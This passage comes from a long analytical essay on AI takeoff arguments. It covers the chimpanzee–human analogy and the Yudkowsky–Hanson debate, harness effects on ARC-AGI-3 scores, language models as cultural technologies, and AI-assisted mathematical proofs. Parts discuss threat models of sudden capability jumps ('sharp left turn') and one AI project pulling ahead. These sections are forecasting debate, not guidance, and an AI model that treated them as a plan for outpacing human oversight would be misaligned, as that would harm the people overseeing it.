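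Yudkowsky considered two kinds of "modest change", one in size and one in design. On size, he noted that our ancestors became much more intelligent without needing brains a thousand times as large. Developers can also add computing power far faster than evolution can add brain tissue. He contrasted a fivefold increase in brain size over about five million years with an AI that might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

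On design, he suggested that general intelligence might have a threshold, like a machine that works far better once the last gear is in place. He also saw a difficulty with this picture, because every stage in a mind's evolution has to be useful to the animal. Perhaps the final changes let the brain monitor and control itself. Or perhaps one improvement led to another. Understanding others may have helped our ancestors understand themselves, which helped them develop language, which then made cleverness more useful in politics. Yudkowsky wrote that the evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, partly because several million years is long enough for many complicated changes.

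### Why the chimpanzees could not catch up

Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell so far behind because they had no way to acquire what humans had. When a useful change arose in our ancestors' brains, it could spread only as humans spread, since separate species can't easily exchange genes. Among humans, inventions also spread by imitation, which limits how far ahead the first people to have them can get. Hanson asked what would stop AI developers from copying one another in the same way.

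Yudkowsky answered that people could not use an AI's improvements, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Hanson replied that other AIs could. Both can be right. Humans competing with AI might be in the chimpanzees' position, but AI companies competing with each other are more like neighbouring farmers, since they can hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. We can't tell from the history of apes whether those companies could keep their improvements secret. In a face-to-face debate in 2011, Hanson said that ideas leak in every industry, while Yudkowsky said that organisations willing to pay for secrecy can keep secrets, as the American National Security Agency does.

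After the 2011 debate, Hanson added a cultural explanation. Chimpanzees have some culture, he wrote, but culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Humans had language, which made their culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands, which gave them more use for it. On this account, the brain's architecture did not have to change much.

He also suggested that chimpanzees are intelligent enough to do simple jobs in human society but can't do them because few animals accept orders. This fits poorly with the cases of Gua and Viki, who grew up in human families and still learned very little of what a child learns. Hanson's explanation also gives some support to the view that AI could pull ahead suddenly. If culture helps only above a threshold, then human capability could have risen suddenly without any sudden change in brains, and something similar might happen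 to AI.

### A step that nobody can take twice

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding argues that AI can't repeat the human leap because people have already made it. Our ancestors went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express physics and biology, and from having no cumulative technology to having tools that each generation improves. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences, after which there can be much less room to improve. Astronomers, for instance, already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer astronomer could only make the predictions slightly better.

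He adds that most of the leap happened between early and modern humans, long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The dates support him. If skulls stopped growing about 200,000 years ago and farming began about 10,000 years ago, humans spent roughly the first 95% of those 200,000 years without farms, cities or writing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ancient and modern humans differ little in biology and that knowledge and technology account for our much greater power.

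This is strong evidence that a capable brain doesn't quickly produce a powerful civilisation by itself. It is weaker evidence about how long a machine would take, because the delay depended partly on how fast people think, talk and raise children. Vinding shows only that nobody can repeat these two steps, and there may be others. Minds that could copy a skill directly, without lessons or practice, would have taken a different step from zero to one.

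Vinding uses chess to question another common picture, in which all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence and AI soon leaves them far behind. A beginner has a chess rating of about 300, the best human ever reached 2,882, and one estimate puts perfect play at around 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. But a player with a 700-point lead can still expect to score more than 98% of the available points. An AI wouldn't need to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees to win almost every time. Chess also has a limit to how well anyone can play, and we don't know how close people are to the limit in science or politics.

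### Would a clever machine be missing something?

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, Levy (2016) accepts that machines may become much more intelligent than people this century, but doubts that intelligence alone would let them outcompete us. He thinks people expect otherwise because they believe in what he calls the Martian model, named after the story of an astronaut who survives alone on Mars through scientific ingenuity. Franklin's men could not survive that way in the Arctic, even though they had each other and three years' food.

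Some apparent faults of the human mind may be useful in a group. A scientist who is fond of a theory looks mainly for evidence in its favour, but a rival looks just as hard for evidence against it. Together they may test it better than two impartial people would. Levy warns that removing such biases from an AI could also remove something that helps groups discover the truth.

Levy concedes that AIs could develop their own culture, with its own ratchet. He hopes they would then want people to flourish, because groups reason better when their members have different points of view. This is a weak guarantee because, as Levy acknowledges, AIs might get the same benefit from differences among themselves.

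Levy's doubts are about a machine that relies on processing power alone. Companies train language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, on enormous quantities of human writing, so these models have had access to much of human culture from the start. This weakens his reason for thinking that AI would fall short, but it also removes one reason to expect a sudden leap. Our ancestors had little culture to learn from and a limited ability to learn it, and each limitation made the other harder to overcome. Language models have never lacked culture to learn from, so they can't suddenly benefit from gaining it.

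Levy considered an AI that learned our culture by reading everything people had digitised. He thought this would not give it a lasting advantage, because knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Some practical skills may also be impossible to learn from text.

*Limits to Learning* argues more broadly that a lack of new data limits any mind, however powerful. The program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days because it could generate unlimited practice by playing against itself. But engineers have to build a new rocket to find out whether it works, and many early rockets blew up. An AI with ambitious plans in the physical world would also have to try things and fail.

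That is a good reason to expect slower progress in rocketry than in Go, but it doesn't show how much an AI could learn from each failure, or how much it could discover by thinking harder about existing data. The same essay claims that individual chimpanzees and humans differ little or not at all in intelligence, which is very hard to reconcile with the results of raising apes in human homes.

### What was evolution selecting for?

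Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that human capability rose abruptly but thinks this happened because of what evolution was selecting for. Richard Ngo quotes his argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes might make them much better at both. Passing on knowledge also benefits a group far more than the individual who does it, so evolution selects for it only weakly.

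If dog breeders select only for speed for a century and then start selecting for a good nose, the dogs' tracking may improve very fast, because the easy improvements are still available. Breeders who selected for tracking from the start would see steadier progress. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the second group, because they want useful systems and can test for usefulness at every stage.

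The steady progress he predicts would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in detail. Yudkowsky said that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans by adding fairly few genes to an animal suited to a chimpanzee's problems. He concluded that there must be places where a small change in a mind's design makes it useful for a much wider range of tasks. He added that having most of a technology often brings very little of its effect. For example, chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they don't build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers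 are aiming for general ability.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If the monkeys' abilities rose smoothly, then humans rose abruptly because of the odd route that evolution took. If their abilities still jumped, then the abruptness comes from the way minds gain power, and AI developers might run into it too. Ngo leaned slightly towards the second answer.

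His reply to Christiano has two parts. First, he gives about a 50% chance that simple changes would have made other animals much better at accumulating culture. Perhaps culture isn't worth much to an animal that copies too inaccurately to preserve it, or perhaps language and teaching depend on other mental abilities that take a long time to evolve. If so, culture would have appeared suddenly even if evolution had been selecting for it.

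Second, he gives only a 30% chance that developers will keep finding all the simple and powerful improvements to AI. Most of the field dismissed neural networks for years after the 1969 book *Perceptrons* described their limitations. Developers also rely on automatic training whose results they don't fully understand. They may train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that it becomes good at others, much as evolution selected humans for life on the savannah and they also became capable of physics.

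If both parts of Christiano's objection have to hold, and their probabilities are independent, the objection has a 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, chance of being right. One reader concluded that Ngo should be about 85% confident that it fails. Ngo answered that he had changed his mind only slightly, because each further reply is less certain to be about the right question. If the objection fails, the chimpanzee analogy counts as evidence again, but that doesn't make a sudden takeoff 85% likely.

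Another reader objected that developers don't have to be especially clever for Christiano to be right, as long as they keep choosing systems for their usefulness. This seems correct for small improvements, but an important idea that everyone has overlooked could still cause a jump when somebody finds it. Ngo also points out, in Christiano's favour, that people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly, so a system with serious gaps can already be useful, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

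### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans pulled ahead because culture let them keep some of what each generation learned. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but most of what they know is lost when they die, and their young start again.

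Pope illustrates the possible gain with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

Evolution makes about one adjustment in the same period, when some members of the species leave more offspring than others. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This estimate assumes that one adjustment to a brain achieves at least as much as one adjustment by evolution. That is impossible to check, but the gap is so large that culture could still be faster even if the assumption were badly wrong.

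Developers avoid this waste by putting most of their computing power into one large model. They don't train millions of separate models, each with far more computing power than they use to choose between them, and then delete everything the models learned. They usually train the next model from the beginning, but it also uses much more computing power. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …, or about 11% of what the new one needs. Reusing all that work perfectly would help, but it wouldn't resemble the start of human culture.

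Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of evolution in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals pass on plenty without genes, as their young imitate them, inherit useful microbes from them and, in some species, live behind dams they built. Because this is so useful, Kulveit doubts that evolution left a huge amount of learning unused for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks the decisive change may have been that culture began to evolve in its own right, with ideas spreading, changing and competing across many brains.

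Experiments support him on the basic facts by showing that chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn a technique from others that they did not find alone. But animals pass on only a narrow range of things, and a dam doesn't contain instructions for building a better one. So Pope could be wrong that death erases everything but still right that it erases most of what could build up into science.

Kulveit also invents an example to show how a very small amount of information could matter. In a fantasy world, anyone who repeats the right string of 128 ones and zeros can cast a spell that makes survival much easier. Animals there might have long been able to pass on far more than 128 digits, yet everything would still change when one of them found the right string. He concludes that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule out a sudden change in AI. This fairly answers Pope's claim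 that evolution offers no lesson, but it also gives Yudkowsky little support, because an event we don't understand is poor evidence for a forecast.

Kulveit's example from AI is a stronger challenge to Pope. Someone can explain a new idea to the language model GPT-4, but the explanation won't carry over to a new conversation. A widely used model has an enormous number of conversations, and if little of what it works out in them lasts, AI may be losing a lot of learning after all. We don't know how valuable that learning is, because many of those conversations probably contain nothing new for the model to learn.

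### Brains that had no teacher

Supporters of the cultural objections still have to explain why humans developed their culture without being given it, while chimpanzees never produced anything like it. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes this the centre of the brain-first case in *Foom and doom 1* (2025). He argues that the same brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, though evolution hadn't selected it for any of them, and that humans had no cleverer species to keep their larger projects on track.

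Byrnes also points to children who created a language. Nicaraguan Sign Language developed after new schools brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and 1980s. The children had no shared sign language to copy, but they made one with a grammar. By contrast, he expects that a language model trained on no grammatical language would never produce any.

He concludes that the human brain uses a learning method that language models lack, and that someone will eventually discover it. An AI that used this method would not need our culture as a starting point. He guesses that it could learn to match a human on a single gaming graphics card. That would make a takeoff much more sudden, because a small team could train such an AI on hardware that millions of people own. The guess is very uncertain. One reader replied that a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, so storing even one byte for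 each would require about 100 terabytes, far more than such a card can hold.

The examples also show how much a capable brain gains from other people. Deaf children who grow up without other signers usually invent gestures for use at home, but not a full language. It took a community to create one in Nicaragua, and younger children made it more systematic than older ones had. Farming also came after foragers had spent a long time burning land and encouraging useful plants. Almost every individual human had teachers, even though humanity as a whole had none from outside. The history therefore shows that human brains could start culture without an outside teacher, but not how quickly one such brain, or a few, could have built it up.

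Byrnes expects that language models will never found and run a billion-dollar company by themselves, however much developers improve them. He mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved, as a problem that can resist a long search even if the answer turns out to be simple. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Language models can therefore help produce new knowledge. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof without any experiment, whereas a new company has to deal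 with customers.

AI could also build up a culture faster than people did. In the 2008 debate, guest contributor Carl Shulman pointed out that if human brains were copied onto computers, only one copy would have to study a new skill. If a million people each need 1,000 hours to learn a programming language, they need a billion hours in total, while a million copies need only 1,000, because the owner can train one and then duplicate it. The same is true of any AI whose learning its owner can save and copy.

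Exact copying would also prevent the loss of skill between master and apprentice in Henrich's model. But it would prevent lucky mistakes too, so improvements would have to come from deliberate experiments or from copies that learn different things. Yudkowsky adds that a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. One cycle does much less than one neuron, so a machine wouldn't think 20 million times as fast as a person, but it need not be limited to the pace at which people learn and talk.

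### Which conclusions hold on either account?

The argument about chimpanzees supports several different predictions, and not all of them depend on whether brains or culture did more for humans.

| Prediction about AI | If better brains did most of the work | If culture did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Capability could grow much faster than evolution could raise it | Supported | Supported |
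| A small change in design could eventually have huge effects | Supported | Supported if the change helps AIs build on earlier work |
| More computing power would be enough | Some support, since brains tripled in size | Little support, since most technology came after brains stopped growing |
| Capability would jump soon after a change in design | Possible, if a late change in the brain's wiring started the growth of technology | Unlikely, unless the AI already has a rich culture or can build one quickly |
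| One AI project would leave all the others behind | Only if rivals can't copy it | Only if rivals can't copy it |

The first prediction is the safest, because people went from scattered farms to spacecraft in about 10,000 years, which is very little time for evolution. The last is the least certain, because it depends on secrecy and competition among developers, and chimpanzees could not compete with humans by learning from their research.

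The second prediction holds on both accounts, but developers would have to look for different changes. If better brains were the main cause of the rise of humans, a better way of learning or reasoning could be enough. If the main cause was culture, a system that keeps and shares what it learns might matter more than a cleverer one. Language models complicate the choice because they already have a large part of human culture. On the cultural account, if they got better at using it, the effects might show up quickly, without the long delay between modern brains and modern technology.

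A takeoff could also be fast for reasons unrelated to human evolution. Pope, who rejects the evolutionary argument entirely, still thinks AI could speed up its own development by doing AI research or by running experiments to collect the data it needs. He expects this progress to be less abrupt than the beginning of human culture and easier to study in advance.

Even if we could explain human origins perfectly, they would still be a single case. That case shows that such a rise is possible but not that it is likely, because only a species that had already gone through one could ask how likely it was.

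## Where does an AI system's ability reside?

A language model has already absorbed a large part of human culture before it starts work, so it is hard to say how much of its ability is its own. The same is true of an accountant, whose results depend on her brain, but also on her training, time, software and reference books, and on clients who explain what they need. Her employer could find out how much the software matters by replacing it and changing nothing else. This method works better on AI than on people, because a model can repeat a task with no memory of the first attempt.

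### Six places to look

| Where ability could lie | What it is | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a trained model that store what it learned | Swap the model and keep the task and software |
| Training text | The human writing the model learned from | Train the same kind of model on different text |
| Run-time reasoning | The working a model produces before it answers | Allow the same model more or less of it |
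| Harness | The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions | Swap the software and keep the model |
| Stores of checked knowledge | Libraries, databases and proof checkers outside the model | Take away access to them |
| People and organisations | Those who choose problems, give guidance and check results | Give the same system to other users, or let it work unguided |

Weights and training text are the hardest to separate, because the text affects the system only through the weights. Nobody outside the companies can retrain a leading model without its mathematics books to see what it loses. The nearest substitute is a system that never had the books, such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports another example, from a contest in visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards,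 scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. It presumably owed little to human writing, although people designed both the puzzles and the training. The best entry on the contest's private leaderboard scored 91.25%.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores compare

The newer test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzle games. At each turn the system receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, and it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more moves than the median for people who completed that level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

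The foundation behind the test, ARC Prize, reports results with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it keeps. The "provider adapter" uses the memory features a company built for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the older parts of a long session.

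| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives these figures for December. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had put Fable 5.2 at 79% in November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Astra's two scores show the effect of the harness, since the weights and the kind of game are the same, and they differ by about 30 points. Comparing Fable and Astra on the standard harness shows the effect of the model, meaning the weights together with all the text and training that produced them. Fable leads by about 11 points, but a common interface may suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it removes something they rely on. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's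 81.2% can't separate the two effects, because both the model and the harness differ.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also varies run-time reasoning, using Astra's predecessor:

| Reasoning allowed | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
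| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Suppose we start with low reasoning on the standard harness and want to divide the credit for reaching 98.6% between reasoning and the adapter. Raising reasoning to the maximum first adds 45.2 points, and the adapter then adds 35.9. Switching to the adapter first adds 80.5 points, and maximum reasoning then adds only 0.6. The total is 81.1 points either way, but the shares depend on the order, as they did for brains and culture in the invented example of a hundredfold rise in capability.

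A model with a good memory probably needs less reasoning because it doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. But scores this close to 100% also leave little room for extra reasoning to help, and it might still help in harder games.

Oddly, the model scored higher on the standard harness with no reasoning allowed (the top row) than with a little reasoning, and the adapter still raised the no-reasoning score by 61.5 points. There should be almost no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the record.

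Changing the model has mattered as much as changing the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's own setup. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached 62.7%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. If the setup stayed much the same, most of that rise must have come from the models.

### One model in three harnesses

OpenAI wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so badly at simple-looking games when it had just solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind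 them.

The researchers kept the model's reasoning and summarized text instead of deleting it. On the same 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the test for its model's low score, but the change was small and easy to describe, and ARC Prize later saw a similar pattern with its own adapter. This is good evidence that the same weights can perform very differently depending on what information the software retains.

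According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that using the same settings for everyone keeps comparisons between models fair. That is a good reason to rank models with a standard harness, but the resulting score can badly underestimate what a customer could do with a model.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got much further with the same model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with its weights unchanged. This score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Anyone can also play the public games, so developers can adapt a harness to them.

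Schema's main idea comes from science, where people took centuries to develop the habit of proposing a rule, predicting what should follow and revising the rule when the prediction fails. The researchers put that habit into software, so they and the scientific tradition behind them deserve some of the credit for the 95.35%. Still, the instructions would be useless to a model that couldn't write the program.

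The division between model and harness can also shift, because a model can in effect write part of its own harness. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the model built new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It also invented a compact notation for its notes.

### Models as cultural technologies

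In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that these models are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, though the price itself does not think. Similarly, a model that explains how to prune an apple tree is condensing what many gardeners have written.

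Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They describe each of a model's weights as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange", and they think ability has often belonged to a system more than to anyone in it. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, though the accounting system could manage things he couldn't.

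This view explains well why a model can give sensible advice about trees without ever having seen one, but it explains less well where the ability is now. An accountant also learned nearly everything she knows from other people, but we still say she can do the accounts. Access to culture isn't enough without the ability to absorb it, as the home-raised chimpanzees Gua and Viki showed.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores raise the same problem. Between July and September, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC Prize's setup, and people can't have written enough new text in those months to explain the gain. OpenAI may have chosen better training text, but companies also train models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This way, a model can learn things that are in no book, although people usually still choose the problems.

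A cultural technology can also be an agent. A company, for example, is a set of rules and roles that lets people combine what they know, and it makes plans and acts on them.

### Arguments inside one model

If models learned from human conversation, they may have learned to reason by simulating a conversation. Kim, Lai and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which studied models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary language models, including close relatives of those two. Another AI model then judged whether the written reasoning resembled a discussion.

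The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions more often than their ordinary counterparts did. After adjusting for the length of the working, the share of answers containing this behaviour was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B. Both models also changed perspective and reconciled opposing views more often. On a chemistry problem, the judge found five distinct voices in DeepSeek-R1's working, including a sceptic who kept checking the others' assumptions. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

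To test whether conversation helps produce correct answers, the researchers altered the internal activity of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool that splits this activity into 32,768 patterns, called features, and chose one that tends to appear with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They then added this feature to the model's activity as it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

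| Change to the "Oh!" feature | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Suppressed | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature doubled the model's accuracy and made its reasoning more like a discussion. Because the researchers changed only this feature, the experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between models.

It is less clear that conversation caused the improvement. Suppressing the feature also made the model's reasoning less conversational, but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Other conversational features, chosen at random, improved accuracy by only about four points more than random features unrelated to conversation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from this particular feature, which expresses surprise. Someone adding up a bill alone may also say "oh", then go back and find the mistake. Strengthening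 the feature made the model check its work much more often, though Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain did not come through checking and similar strategies.

They also trained small models by rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and switch perspectives, though neither was rewarded. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training. This suggests that arguing is a useful way to reason and that training will produce it. But the models had already learned from a great deal of human argument, so they did not have to invent it.

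Whether any of this counts as social depends on what makes human groups useful. People in a group often know different things or start from different theories, as Boyle and his critic Francis Line did. The voices inside a model can approach a problem differently, but they all draw on the same knowledge because they come from the same weights.

Sharing weights also limits how well the voices can correct each other. Two human reviewers who each miss one mistake in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both miss only one in a hundred. But a second voice doesn't help when both miss a mistake because their shared training lacked something. Kim and colleagues showed that their AI judge could usually tell speakers apart in transcripts of real debates, but that can't establish that a model's voices are as independent as real speakers.

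The debate inside a model is therefore social in origin and form, but it isn't social learning, because no participant learns from another. Separate copies that had worked on different things would come closer to social learning, since one could pass new information to another. The evidence for the social view of AI is also less varied than it looks, because James Evans co-wrote all three papers used here to support it.

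### Mathematics that was in no book

New mathematical results are a good test of the cultural view. If a model could only retrieve what people had written, it should fail on problems nobody had solved.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

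Because each prompt was given alone, with no follow-up, the user contributed almost nothing while the model was working. Nobody suggested a method or pointed out a dead end, so the credit for finding these arguments belongs to the model and whatever harness it ran in. Some of the problems may already have been solved in overlooked papers, like the Soviet work that Persi Diaconis searched for unsuccessfully for 20 years, but that is unlikely to explain hundreds of results.

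The model still depended heavily on human work. Mathematicians had noticed the problems, stated them precisely and developed most of the methods available for solving them. They had also built a way to check answers. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could verify, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November, had more human guidance. Levent Alpöge guided Claude's approach at first, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The finished proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person writing 100 lines a day about 465 years. Most of that length was avoidable. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed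 a version with 76,000 lines, which would take the same person about two years.

Lean is useful for long proofs because small errors accumulate. If a model gets 999 out of 1,000 steps right, the chance that a 10,000-step argument contains no mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If Lean rejects each faulty step, the model can try that step again, so it succeeds if it can eventually repair every one. Lean also lets other mathematicians accept a result without trusting whoever wrote it. Its volunteers maintain a large shared library of checked definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

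Nobody has repeated the work with one of these contributors missing, so we can't say how much each contributed, but history provides a rough comparison. For 167 years after Bernhard Riemann published the conjecture, some of the best mathematicians in the world had a growing literature about it and did not prove it. For the last several of those years, they also had Lean. Inherited mathematics was therefore not enough, even for very capable mathematicians, so Claude must have added something important. We can't tell from this comparison whether Claude had better ideas or could simply try many more.

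These results rule out the simplest version of the cultural view, in which a model only passes on what people already know. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a technology can combine old knowledge in new ways, and that human inventors mostly do the same. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the model look more like a mathematician than a market price. Depending on inherited knowledge can't count against Claude's intelligence if it doesn't count against Alpöge's.

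But other people had already decided what to prove, and that matters. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers think leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Their next test will focus on inventing new ideas. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a related weakness in everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems, but working out what the user wanted is just as hard for it, so it is most useful to people who know how to set up a task for it. Mathematicians rarely face that difficulty with a famous conjecture, because earlier generations have already written down exactly what would count as an answer.

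## Do AI agents build up knowledge across generations?

An AI model working on a famous conjecture can draw on generations of human work. It is less clear whether models can add to that knowledge themselves, because their weights usually stay fixed after training. An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools) loses whatever it figures out during a task unless some software saves it. Even within one task, the agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software often replaces the older text with a summary, so the agent continues much like a new generation that has only a short record of the previous one's work.

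### Eight people with two lives each

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) gave a similar problem to 80 people, arranged in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten simple video games without knowing the rules. In one game, the player had to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. Each person had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player, who could edit it and pass it on. Each player's pay depended partly on how well the next player did.

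The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. A typical message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did badly made fewer changes to the message, so one poor player rarely ruined a chain. The next player could often beat the whole game.

The researchers compared the chains with people who had played alone and had unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average lone player, in about the same number of lives. Eight people with two lives each therefore learned roughly as much as one person with 16 lives.

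The comparison isn't perfectly fair, though its flaws favor different sides. Lone players had unlimited lives, which gave them less reason to be careful with each one, but they continued from the level they had reached, while each new member of a chain had to start the game again. The message box was also prefilled with the previous message, so a player who wrote nothing still passed that message on in full. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this builds a kind of ratchet into the experiment.

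### Eight agents and a 300-character note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a version of this experiment with AI agents in November. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover the following:

- Two of the lamps indicate the correct dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking.
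- The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first of five marks.
- The second button completes the operation, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move first.
- If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops and the life ends.
- Four completions earn all the marks.

An agent doesn't live long enough to see many lamp patterns, and the starting values change between lives. In an invented example, the dial should be at position 1 when the lamp is dim and position 2 when it is bright. An agent that has seen only the dim lamp may write "turn the dial to 1", which will be wrong for a successor that sees a bright lamp. Someone who had watched both lives could work out that the right dial position depends on the lamp.

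For each world, Liu also wrote a note that gave all the rules in 300 characters or fewer. A fairly weak model reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without this note and 95.8% with it. So if a chain fails, neither the length limit nor clumsy play is a good explanation.

The main comparison was between a lone agent that played eight lives and remembered them all, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Every agent in the chain after the first received only a 300-character note from the one before. The table gives the average marks out of five, which for the chain and the lone agent cover the last four lives.

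| Model | No information | Chain with notes | One agent with full memory | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

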